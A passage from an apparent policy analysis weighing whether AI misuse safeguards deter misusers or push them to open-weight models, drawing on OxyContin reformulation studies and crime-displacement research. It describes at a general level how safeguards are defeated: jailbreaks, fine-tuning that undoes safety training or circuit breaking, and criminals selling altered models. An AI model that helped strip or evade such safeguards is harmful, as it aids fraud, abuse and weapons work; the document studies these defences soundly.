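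For many groups, the nearest substitute may be whatever they did before AI. OpenAI found that the groups it banned were mostly adding AI to existing ways of working. Romance scams, for instance, are much older than chatbots. How much a group loses by going back depends on what AI did for it. In the influence operations in a 2026 OpenAI report, posts from the same AI-generated batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, and the popularity of the posting account seemed to matter more than the text. Human writers might do nearly as well there, which would put *r* close to 1. The Cambodian romance scam in the same report used an automated chatbot and may have been handling hundreds of targets at once, so losing the model could have set it back much more.

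### Why these cases don't give a rate

We can't estimate *s*, the share of misusers who substitute, from these reports because nobody knows how many people the safeguards blocked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says that criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

A company also has trouble seeing where blocked misusers go. OpenAI would not have known that the campaign against Japan's prime minister had gone ahead if someone had not pasted the status reports into ChatGPT. It connected the A2Z actor to Anthropic's case only because Anthropic published its findings. A company loses sight of misusers who move entirely to a private model, and of those who give up. The reports therefore undercount moves, and companies can barely detect quitting.

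The cases are also unusual because scam networks and state-linked groups have staff, budgets and a job to finish, so they probably persist more than an individual acting on impulse. Even if a large share of these groups moved elsewhere, we could not infer what most refused users do. Cicero and Ellis had a similar problem because they interviewed only people in drug treatment.

### Sexual deepfakes

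Misusers most clearly rely on open-weight models to create sexual images. *Open Technical Problems* reports that modified open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Bengio and colleagues report in the Singapore Consensus that AI misuse incidents have grown sharply, particularly those involving cyberattacks, "nudification" (turning an ordinary photo into a fake nude) and other sexual abuse material.

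The popularity of these tools doesn't show that people turned to them because of a refusal. Some users may have first tried a commercial image generator that refused their request, while others may have gone straight to a modified model because they knew it would comply. To show substitution, researchers would need to track what users did when a restriction took effect.

The delay argument is also weak here. People who have downloaded an image model that can already produce a convincing fake can keep using it indefinitely. They don't need a better model, so safeguards on next year's commercial one won't take that ability away from them.

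Restricting a convenient app or website could still reduce the number of people who make these images. Kapoor and colleagues had in mind people with no editing skills, some of whom may be unwilling to install and run a model themselves. How many would give up depends on how easily they could find another app that does the work for them. The Singapore Consensus describes the science of preventing this abuse as comparatively mature. The main obstacles it identifies are getting companies to adopt common standards and building safeguards that people can't easily remove.

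## Whether the drug findings carry over to AI

The new OxyContin tablet pushed people towards heroin because many users were dependent on opioids, a single company replaced its whole supply within months, and heroin was cheap, similar and, in many places, easy to find. The illegal market grew to meet the new demand, and heroin was more dangerous than the pill. If most of these conditions are missing in AI misuse, the drug findings are a poor guide to it, however good the studies are.

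### Demand that outlasts the safeguard

People who depend on opioids become ill without them, which helps explain why so few of the people Cicero and Ellis interviewed had quit. Dependence also makes demand grow. Alpert and colleagues describe a typical path in which people first swallow opioids, then snort or inject them as they build tolerance, then move to heroin, which is more potent and often cheaper. In the surveys they cite, 50% to 85% of recent heroin users had abused other opioids first. So some of the people who took up heroin after 2010 were probably already on this path.

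Being refused by an AI model doesn't cause withdrawal, but demand for misuse can still last for other reasons. Some people make a living from fraud, some hackers work for a state, and a person planning an attack may hold a grievance for years. A fraud group will drop a scheme that stops making money, while a person dependent on opioids may keep buying them at a ruinous price. A refusal that makes misuse more expensive should therefore deter more profit-seekers than the same extra cost would deter dependent opioid users.

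### A close substitute, but usually a weaker one

Switching is easier with AI than with drugs. A heroin user has to find a dealer and risk arrest, but someone who downloads an open-weight model does neither and gets a model only months behind the best closed ones.

The two cases differ most in how much harm the substitute does. Heroin was deadly partly because its quality was so unreliable, and the people it killed were the users themselves. AI misuse mostly hurts other people, and an unreliable model is less useful for hurting them. Poor quality therefore raised *r*, the relative harm of the substitute, for OxyContin users but should lower it for most AI misusers. The main factor that could raise *r* for AI is that no company watches how a private model is used.

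AI companies can also supply the substitute themselves, as Anthropic does when a weaker model answers the questions Fable 5 blocks. At launch that model was Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A misuser who gets a weaker answer has less reason to leave than one who gets nothing, and Anthropic can still see the account. Graham and colleagues similarly wanted people leaving OxyContin to have easy access to methadone and buprenorphine. Anthropic also has a commercial reason for this arrangement, and we don't know whether it keeps misusers from going elsewhere.

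### One maker and one date

Alpert and colleagues distinguish between consumers switching to something else when a drug becomes scarce and producers restoring the supply. When governments restricted the chemicals used to make methamphetamine, producers turned to unregulated ones, and the restrictions affected prices only briefly. Producers couldn't restore the supply of the original OxyContin, because its only maker had withdrawn it and the FDA allowed no generic copies.

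AI is closer to methamphetamine in this respect. Many companies make capable models, each chooses its own safeguards, and none can withdraw the others' products. If customers leave one company because its model refuses their requests, another can release a less guarded model to win them. Substitutes could therefore appear faster in AI than the OxyContin studies suggest.

Most AI misusers, however, have not lost a product they were already using. Purdue took the crushable tablet away from people who were in the habit of using it. Anthropic released Fable 5 with its safeguards already in place, so nobody outside a small vetted group had come to rely on an unguarded version, whether out of habit or for business. A person who meets a refusal on a new model is more like a teenager who never tried the original tablet than a dependent user who could no longer crush it. AI safeguards should therefore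 deter more misuse and cause less switching than the tablet's reformulation did, except when a company tightens the safeguards on a model people already misuse.

The original OxyContin tablets also ran out, but a downloaded model doesn't get used up. If a developer publishes a model with weak safeguards and then a better-guarded successor, people can keep using the first one indefinitely.

It is harder to judge how an illegal market would grow. Heroin dealers needed customers, and more customers brought more dealers. Developers publish free models for other reasons, so those models would be available even without customers who misuse them. Criminals who sell access to altered models do need such customers, and refusals by the best-known models could send them more. Once one of these sellers or a hobbyist publishes an altered model, everyone can use it at no extra cost. The supply could therefore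 grow faster than heroin's did, with far fewer buyers, but we have nothing like Powell and Pacula's state comparison to test this.

### Four kinds of misuser

Supply-side conditions are much the same for everyone who misuses AI, but the strength of demand and the quality of the substitute vary a lot. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

| Misuser | Why demand lasts | How good the substitute is | Relative harm, *r* |
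|---|---|---|---|
| Casual harasser | Often it doesn't | Good, if an app is easy to find | About 1 |
| Fraud group | Income | Good enough for most messages | About 1 |
| Skilled hacker | Income or a state employer | Good for known methods, worse for the hardest attacks | Below 1, but rising |
| Would-be maker of a biological weapon | A settled plan | Poor for someone who can't check the answers | Probably below 1, unless the loss of monitoring outweighs the weaker help |

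A casual harasser, such as a student who wants a fake nude of a classmate, is the kind of misuser least like a dependent opioid user. Many people acting on an impulse will probably give up after a refusal. But far fewer young people started misusing OxyContin after 2010 without a similar fall in new misuse of other opioids, so a drop in misuse of one product isn't enough to show deterrence. If a search engine leads to an app that makes the picture, a refusal by a leading model achieves very little. The harasser's choice may depend more on app stores and search results than on the strength of that model's safeguards.

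Fraud groups come closest to the OxyContin pattern in how many would switch to another model. They have staff and a steady motive, some already use several models, and an open-weight model can write a convincing scam message. Switching would not make them much more harmful, so the likely result is that total harm barely changes and the company can no longer monitor them. Refusals could do more against automated scams like the Cambodian one, since a small rise in cost might make those unprofitable.

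Skilled hackers can test the code a weaker model writes, so they lose less than other misusers by switching to one. Once an open-weight model can carry out a particular attack, *r* for that attack approaches 1, and the outcome depends mainly on whether defenders have fixed the flaws by then.

Someone trying to make a biological weapon is probably persistent, like the heroin user, but switching probably affects them differently. A novice needs many correct answers and can't check them, so having to use a weaker model is a serious handicap. That handicap would disappear if an open-weight model became as good as the safeguarded one at the relevant biology.

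Someone trying to build a weapon may be extremely rare and still account for more expected harm than all other misusers combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 harassers each do 1 unit of harm, and one other person has a 0.1% chance of making a weapon that does 100 million units. The expected harm from that person is 100,000 units, ten times the harassers' total. A safeguard that stops 90% of the harassers prevents 9,000 units. If it also drives the weapon maker to a private model, and the loss of monitoring raises the chance of success to 0.11%, it adds 10,000 units, for a net increase of 1,000. If the private model is instead weak enough to cut the chance to 0.05%, the safeguard prevents another 50,000 units.

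No single OxyContin user could account for most of the harm. It was spread over thousands of deaths, which is why economists could measure it in state death rates.

### Watching and updating

AI companies can respond to problems much faster than drug makers. Reformulated Opana ER stayed on sale for years after Tennessee's health warning, whereas Anthropic fixed the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in under three weeks. AI companies can also loosen safeguards quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported such a change about two months after the model's launch.

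AI companies also see misuse as it happens, whereas Purdue and FDA had to wait for surveys and poison-centre reports. But better monitoring and faster repairs only reduce harm from people who still use the company's service, and they may encourage determined misusers to leave sooner.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

One alternative to a refusal layer is to stop the model from acquiring the ability at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text that left out material related to biological weapons.

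The filter flagged any text that contained at least two key terms from a list drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter version threw out everything it flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. They dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, because picking the longest answer on the original test was right 46% of the time. In a harder format, where a model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their unrelated abilities.

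In the more important test, O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 305 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant biology across 10,000 training steps. The filtered models largely resisted this, whereas other safeguards typically fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a finished model processes dangerous topics.

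The attack's ten thousand steps took only 17 hours on two data-centre chips. At a hypothetical $4 an hour per chip, that is $136, less than the $200 that earlier researchers spent undoing the safety training of several Llama models. The result is good evidence that filtering defeats quick, cheap tampering with a model of this size, but a professional team could spend thousands of times more.

Filtered models can also use dangerous information that someone gives them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the passage could read it without the model, so the model gives limited extra help. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so when a novice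 needs a model to explain and combine dozens of papers.

Later work suggests that filtering can be made stronger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered models on medicine with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering worked better as models grew, which is encouraging because large models are the main worry, but the largest they tested had only 1.8 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model against medical knowledge while it was learning everything else. In a model with 1 billion parameters, undoing this took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing filtering alone.

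It is less clear how well filtering works for specialised biology models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded those of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms. Other researchers then fine-tuned the model on the missing genomes and improved some of the abilities that could be misused.

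Filtering also seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Coding skill is valuable to both honest customers and hackers, so a company can't remove it without ruining the product. Filtering could therefore do a lot against would-be weapon makers but little against hackers, fraud groups or people who want insulting messages.

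Even perfect filtering leaves other models available. In the earlier invented example, 40% of misusers continue with *k* at 0.7, 50% substitute and 10% quit, so total harm is 0.28 + 0.5*r* times its original level. If the company removed the ability completely, and the 40% who had continued substituted or quit in the same five-to-one ratio as the others, about 83% of misusers would substitute and 17% would quit. Total harm would then be about 0.83*r* times its original level.

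Removing the ability leads to less total harm than the refusal layer here only if *r*, the substitute's harm relative to the original's, is below 0.84. With a weaker substitute (*r* = 0.7), total harm is 58% of its original level after removal, compared with 63% under the refusal layer. With a substitute twice as harmful as the original, it is 167% after removal, compared with 128%. Removing a capability therefore makes more sense for AI, where the substitute is usually weaker, than it did for opioids.

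### Fewer pills in West Virginia

Cutting the supply of a drug is the closest parallel to removing a capability from an AI model. In a West Virginia study, Lundstrom and colleagues examined whether falling shipments or the reformulation better explained the shift to deaths from illegal opioids.

They used an interrupted time series, which looks for a change in a trend after a chosen date. They fitted this equation to the share of opioid deaths that involved illegal opioids:

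**yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Pₜ + εₜ**

Here yₜ is the share in quarter *t*, and β₁ is the trend before the chosen date. Pₜ is zero until that date and then rises by one each quarter, so β₂ is the change in trend. The error term εₜ allows for each quarter resembling the one before. For illegal opioids, the share had no appreciable trend before the change, so the final model left out β₁. Afterwards the share rose by about 2 percentage points a quarter.

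The date of the reformulation is known, but the date when supply began to fall had to be estimated. Lundstrom and colleagues did this by fitting a smooth curve to federal records of oxycodone and hydrocodone shipments and finding its peak. The peak was in 2011 if shipments were counted in tablets, and in the last quarter of 2012 if they were measured by strength. The table shows how well a model using each date fitted the data, allowing six months for an effect. A lower score means a better fit, and a difference of 2 is usually enough to prefer one model.

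| Date tested | Score for illegal opioids | Score for prescription opioids |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in tablets, 2011 | −189.4 | −188.6 |
| Reformulation, 2010 | −185.6 | −185.5 |
| Peak in strength, 2012 | −180.7 | −178.3 |

The argument that shrinking supplies caused the shift in deaths therefore depends on measuring supply by the number of tablets. If supply means the total amount of opioid, the reformulation date fits better, by about 5 points for illegal opioids. The total amount is arguably the better measure of what a dependent user wants, and by that measure supply was still growing when deaths began to shift.

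The fall in supply was also modest. By the end of 2014, shipments were 15.2% below their peak when measured in tablets and 9.7% below when measured by strength. Other changes, especially the arrival of fentanyl, must explain much of the shift to illegal opioids. The study had no comparison state, and Lundstrom and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish cause.

Their explanation is no more reassuring about removing capabilities from an AI model than the usual one. If they are right, people turned to heroin and fentanyl when they could no longer get pills, most of which had never been made harder to abuse. The study gives no reason to think that cutting a drug's supply avoids the substitution caused by making tablets harder to abuse.

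### Limiting strong models to verified users

A company can also limit a model's full capability to people it has checked. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos went to about 150 organisations from April 2026. In June, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that by November organisations could apply for Mythos through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

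Under this arrangement, strict safeguards block less legitimate work, because a vaccine researcher can get help that the public version refuses. But someone who is refused help with misuse can still switch to another company's model. The public version also still has the capability, so someone who jailbreaks Fable could use it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest closing that gap by combining verification with filtering. A company could leave sensitive knowledge out of the model, keep it in a separate database, and give the model access only when a trusted user asks. Jailbreaking the public version would then expose much less sensitive knowledge.

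OxyContin always had a form of verified access, since a doctor had to prescribe it. People got around this by visiting several doctors or going to a pill mill. An AI verification programme could fail in similar ways if an applicant lies, an employee misuses a login, or a company approves customers too freely. But a closed model, unlike a dispensed pill, stays on computers that the company or its partners control, so the company can record each request and cut off a customer who abuses the access. It loses that control if someone steals the model's parameters, because the thief can run the model without any of the filters.

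### Delaying release

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed delays to the release and training of new models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused general release of new frontier models and that its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. Of these delays, the pause in release bears most directly on misuse.

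Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve the security of the model's parameters and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what Anthropic intends. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

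While a model's release is delayed, members of the public can't jailbreak it or use it to do harm. But Amodei also writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a rival with weak safeguards is two months behind, a six-month pause keeps the capability from misusers for only about two months. For the other four months, misusers can use the rival's model while Anthropic's ordinary customers wait for a better-guarded one.

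Delaying training may gain even less time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The forecast covers when these capabilities arrive, not how much misuse a pause on releasing a finished model prevents.

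In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers choose. That is largely true of a single closed system, but someone intent on misuse can choose among systems. Amodei hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's precautions, which would leave fewer systems without safeguards to switch to. He opposes stopping AI development entirely, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

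If the makers of OxyContin and Opana ER had reformulated their drugs at the same time, they would have removed the closest legal substitute, but heroin would still have been available. Similarly, an agreement on safeguards among the leading AI companies would remove the closest substitutes but would not affect the models people have already downloaded.

Measures that act after someone has obtained the capability avoid this problem because they work whichever model the person used. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of identifying fake sexual images and stopping them from spreading on social media. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, similarly works on heroin as well as OxyContin. Anderljung and Hazell prefer such measures where they are enough, because these interfere less with legitimate use. By that reasoning, limits on the models themselves are easiest to justify for biological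 weapons, where a later response may come too late, and hardest to justify for fraud, where a bank can block a payment no matter which model wrote the message.

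## Measurements that would separate deterrence from redirection

Refusal rates, jailbreak success rates and counts of banned accounts all describe one company's product, as OxyContin's sales figures did. These measures can improve both when misusers give up and when they switch to something else. To tell deterrence from redirection, researchers need to measure harm across everything a misuser might turn to, including search engines and methods that involve no AI.

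These figures can also change even if misuse stays the same. A company bans more accounts when its monitoring improves. Its refusal rate may fall after it tightens a safeguard, because the people it used to refuse have left. Even the risk calculation in the example safety case, which AISI helped write, starts from tests of one product.

Researchers could better tell whether safeguards deter misuse or redirect it by comparing groups before and after a safeguard changes, following known misusers from one provider to the next, running randomised trials, or monitoring the forums where misusers talk.

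### Comparing groups around a dated change

The OxyContin studies worked because some states had relied on the original tablet more than others. An AI version of these studies would start from the date when a company tightened a safeguard, withdrew a model or blocked a region. Researchers would then compare total misuse between groups that had relied heavily on that model and groups that had not.

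Powell and Pacula considered it essential that their measure of exposure was specific to OxyContin and counted only nonmedical use. The survey named OxyContin and showed people pictures of the tablets so that they wouldn't confuse them with other oxycodone. Researchers studying AI would similarly need to measure how much each group had misused the particular model being studied. The number of subscribers in a country would be a poor substitute, since most subscribers never misuse anything. The researchers would also need data on harm collected by someone other than the model's maker, such as banks' records of fraud losses.

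It may be better to compare kinds of misuse than countries or states. Overdose records list where the dead person lived, but a scam network in Cambodia can rob people on several continents, and the victims' police may never learn where the offenders were. For example, romance scammers might have used one company's model for 60% of their messages, and fake-invoice scammers for 20%, before the company blocked both. If total losses from romance scams then fell by 12% relative to losses from invoice scams, the block would have prevented about 3% of losses for each 10 percentage points of earlier reliance on the model. If losses from the two kinds of scam kept rising and falling together even though both groups had stopped using the model, most of the misuse had probably moved elsewhere.

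This design assumes that the two kinds of scam would have followed the same trend without the block, which is a strong assumption when new models come out every few weeks. Substitutes can also spread to the comparison group. If blocked romance scammers pay someone to alter an open-weight model, invoice scammers can use it too, and the comparison will miss the extra harm they do with it. The household survey of former OxyContin misusers may have had the same weakness, since a bigger heroin market affected everyone.

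Some events come close to the tests researchers need. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for a known period in June 2026, but the model had been public for only three days, so few people could have come to rely on it. The company loosened the model's biology safeguards in August, which allows a test in reverse. If the safeguards had sent people elsewhere, some of them might have come back.

Purdue replaced its tablet everywhere at once. An AI company could set up a much better test by introducing a new filter region by region, a few weeks apart, in random order. Choosing individual accounts at random would work less well, because someone blocked by the new filter could open another account. Delaying a filter in some regions is easier to defend when the filter targets spam than when it targets biological weapons.

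### Following known misusers

Researchers could also find out what each person did after a company refused or banned them. This is the most direct way to estimate *c*, *s* and *q*, the shares who continue, substitute and quit. Several companies would have to match their records for the same person, using details such as phone numbers and payment cards.

Janoff, Perrin and colleagues (2016), in *Protocol*, planned a study of this kind for opioids, which FDA required and Purdue paid for. They would use the medical records of about 7.5 million people who had belonged to Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, on the northern West Coast over a ten-year period, and link members' prescriptions to their overdoses and to state death records. The study would include people with no opioid prescription and count heroin poisonings, so someone who gave up OxyContin for heroin would stay in the data.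 The team also planned to interview survivors and the relatives of people who had died.

Even a group of AI companies that shared records would lose track of anyone who switched to a private model. If 30 of 100 banned misusers turned up at other companies, the share who substituted could be anything from 30% to 100%. Interviews could narrow the range. In 1984 the criminologists Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright reported that 43% of the burglars they interviewed would look for another target if something stopped them. But researchers mostly interview offenders who were caught or were willing to talk, and these may not be typical.

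Some banned misusers would have stopped anyway, so the study also needs a comparison group. It could compare people whose behaviour only just triggered a ban with people who only just avoided one, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. The result would apply to borderline cases, but perhaps not to the most determined misusers.

### Randomised trials

A trial can measure how much less a misuser achieves with each alternative. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience attempted safe tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus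 the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the 6.6% rate they saw without AI, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

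Other results suggest that AI helped a little. Participants with AI were more likely to complete 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn laboratory technique better by watching someone do it.

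If models from mid-2025 added little to what novices could do in a laboratory, refusing to help those novices prevented little. Newer models may help more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

No group in the trial used a guarded model or an open-weight one. We therefore can't use it to estimate how much help a refusal layer removes, or how much of that help a misuser could get back by switching to an open-weight model. A trial that could answer both questions would give the same task to four groups: people with no AI, people with a guarded model they may try to jailbreak, people with an unguarded model, and people with an open-weight model whose refusals have been removed.

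Here are some invented success rates for such a trial.

| Group | Success rate | Divided by the unguarded rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model | 40% | 1 |
| Open-weight model, refusals removed | 30% | 0.75 |
| Guarded model | 20% | 0.5 |
| No AI | 10% | 0.25 |

If harm is proportional to success, *k* (the harm from someone who continues) is 0.5. The relative harm of the substitute, *r*, is 0.75 for someone who switches to the open-weight model and 0.25 for someone who goes back to using only the internet. If 40% of misusers continue and 50% substitute, as in the earlier example, and everyone who substitutes chooses the open-weight model, total harm is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 58% of its original level.

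The trial would not show how many real misusers continue, substitute or quit. Paid volunteers have no crime to commit and no fear of arrest, so they may give up sooner than a committed misuser or take risks that someone afraid of arrest wouldn't. Researchers could give some of the guarded group the option of installing the open-weight model and count how many do, which would at least show how much a small inconvenience matters. The trial would also not measure the harm from no longer being able to monitor people who switch to private models.

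Such a trial would also have to be large. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, or nearly 1,300 people across four groups. Counting intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, gets more information from fewer people. Trials of hacking on a simulated network or of writing scam messages would be much cheaper, because each attempt might take hours instead of weeks.

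### Monitoring forums

In *Monitoring of Internet Forums to Evaluate Reactions*, McNaughton, Coplan and colleagues (2014) tracked reactions to the reformulated OxyContin on seven online forums where people who misuse drugs swap advice. They collected almost 6.9 million posts between 2008 and September 2013. OxyContin came up in 6 to 8 of every 1,000 posts before the reformulation, nearly 11 when the new tablet arrived, and about 3.5 by the end of the period.

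They also sorted samples of posts by whether the writer endorsed or discouraged abusing the drug. The ratio of endorsing to discouraging posts fell to 43% of its earlier level. People posted 37 methods for defeating the new tablet, 32 of which seemed to work. But of the 5,677 posts that mentioned the new tablet, only 498 reported abusing it by one of these methods, and 41 of those involved injection.

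These results fit redirection as well as deterrence. McNaughton and colleagues compared posts about OxyContin with posts about two other prescription opioids, Vicodin and Dilaudid. Discussion of those two stayed fairly steady, so interest doesn't seem to have moved to them. But the researchers didn't track posts about heroin, the substitute that mattered most. Some of the co-authors worked for Purdue, OxyContin's manufacturer.

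For AI, researchers could count posts about jailbreaking a particular model, posts recommending alternatives, and advertisements for altered models. This assumes that discussion tracks use, which is doubtful because enthusiasts may discuss jailbreaks they never use for harm, and serious criminals may not discuss their methods in public. It is also hard to tell which version a post is about, since an AI company can change its filters without renaming the model. OxyContin kept its name after the reformulation, and 69% of the posts that an automatic search found for the new tablet were not about it.

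The price of a substitute may be more informative than posts. It should rise if more people want the substitute, unless supply grows just as fast. Researchers could track what criminal services charge for jailbroken access, but models that anyone can download free have no price to track.

The three views predict different results from each kind of study.

| Study | Deterrence | Redirection | Conditional view |
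|---|---|---|---|
| Groups around a dated change | Total harm falls most where people relied on the model most | Misuse of the model falls but total harm doesn't | Total harm falls only where substitutes are poor or demand is weak |
| Known misusers | Most stop offending | Most turn up elsewhere or carry on without AI | Casual misusers stop and organised groups move |
| Randomised trial | People who meet a refusal do much worse, even when they may switch | People with an open-weight model do as well as those with an unguarded one | Switching works for some tasks and not others |
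| Forums | Talk of the model falls and talk of alternatives doesn't rise | Talk of alternatives rises as talk of the model falls | The shift appears only for some kinds of misuse |

### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists face the same problem when police clear one street and crime may simply move to the next. In 2003 Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised a simple measure for this, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, gives the formula:

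**WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)**

A is the amount of crime in the target area, B is the amount in the places it might move to, and C is the amount in a control area that the police action should not affect. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the action. For an AI safeguard, A would be misuse of the guarded model and B would be misuse of other models. C could be a kind of misuse the safeguard doesn't cover.

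Dividing by C removes any general rise or fall. The denominator then measures the change in misuse of the guarded model, and the numerator measures the change elsewhere. If misuse of the guarded model fell, a negative quotient suggests some of it moved elsewhere. A quotient below −1 means misuse elsewhere grew by more than misuse of the guarded model fell. A positive quotient means misuse also fell elsewhere, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

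Suppose that monthly cases of misuse on a guarded model fall from 200 to 120, cases on other models rise from 100 to 150, and the control series stays at 1,000. Then

**WDQ = (0.150 − 0.100) ÷ (0.120 − 0.200) = 0.05 ÷ −0.08 = −0.625**

If the safeguard caused both changes, 50 of the 80 cases in the drop (62.5%) moved to other models. Total harm falls only if those 50 cases do less harm than the 80 would have done, so *r* must be below 80/50, or 1.6. The earlier rule gives the same answer. Of the original 200 cases, 60% continued, 25% moved and 15% disappeared, so the break-even value is 1 + 0.15/0.25 = 1.6.

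The result depends heavily on the control. If the control series had risen from 1,000 to 1,250 because people were using AI more overall, we would have expected 250 cases on the guarded model and 125 on the others. The safeguard would then have prevented 130 cases on the guarded model and moved only 25 to the others. The quotient would be about −0.19 and the break-even *r* would be 5.2, even though the observed counts for both groups were the same.

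Counts this small also make the estimates imprecise. If cases occur independently, a 95% interval for the share that moved in the original example runs from about 20% to 150%, so the break-even *r* could be anywhere from 5 to about 0.7. A company would need much larger counts, or many months of data, to tell whether its safeguard had reduced total harm.

Cahill stresses that the quotient is descriptive, so it can indicate that crime may have moved but cannot establish how much or why. In the AI example, some of the 50 extra cases could involve people who had never tried the guarded model. Researchers also have to decide how far to look. Cahill studied public housing redevelopment and drew two rings around each site, reaching 1,000 and 2,000 feet. In an AI study, the inner ring might be rival chatbots, and the outer ring might be open-weight models and criminal services. A study that stopped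 at the inner ring could mistake a move to open-weight models for deterrence.

### How often crime moves

Preventive measures displace crime less often than many people expect. In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder or less rewarding to commit. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the tests and a diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond the measure's target, in 27%. In the 13 studies with enough data to calculate the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), any displacement offset only part of the reduction in crime. Later reviews of policing in small areas, by Bowers and colleagues in 2011 and Braga and colleagues in 2012, also found that benefits were at least as likely to spread as crime was to move.

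Cahill's results were less uniform. At two redeveloped housing sites in Washington, D.C., the quotients consistently suggested that the benefits had spread to the surrounding streets. At three sites in Milwaukee, the quotients were mixed, and some suggested displacement.

A crackdown's benefits can spread because offenders overestimate its reach or decide that the next target isn't worth the effort. Similarly, after one chatbot refuses a request, a person may assume that the others will refuse too, or worry that someone is now watching.

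However, most of this research checked whether crime had moved to nearby places. Burglars prefer areas they know, so moving to an unfamiliar one takes effort and adds risk, while switching to another AI model may take only a few minutes. Switching models most closely resembles what criminologists call tactical displacement, in which offenders commit the same crime by another method. Guerette and Bowers found 49 tests of it, but most were too poorly designed to give a reliable answer.

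One of the better studies, by Bowers and colleagues (2004), looked at gates that closed off the alleys behind houses. Burglars began entering through the front more often, but burglary fell substantially overall. Total harm can therefore fall even when some offenders change their methods.

The reviews may also miss displacement that did happen. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, which uses a Minneapolis policing experiment as its example, argues that researchers usually design evaluations to detect a programme's main effect, so the evaluations are poorly suited to detecting crime that moves elsewhere. Only 5% of the tests Guerette and Bowers reviewed checked whether offenders had changed the time of their crimes, but 36% of those found a shift. Researchers may have checked mainly where they already suspected a shift, so 36% is probably not typical.

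The burglary evidence helps balance the OxyContin evidence because most of the people studied weren't physically dependent on what the safeguard took away. It makes full displacement less plausible as a default assumption for AI, but we can't use it to estimate AI's displacement rate.

### What the counts would miss

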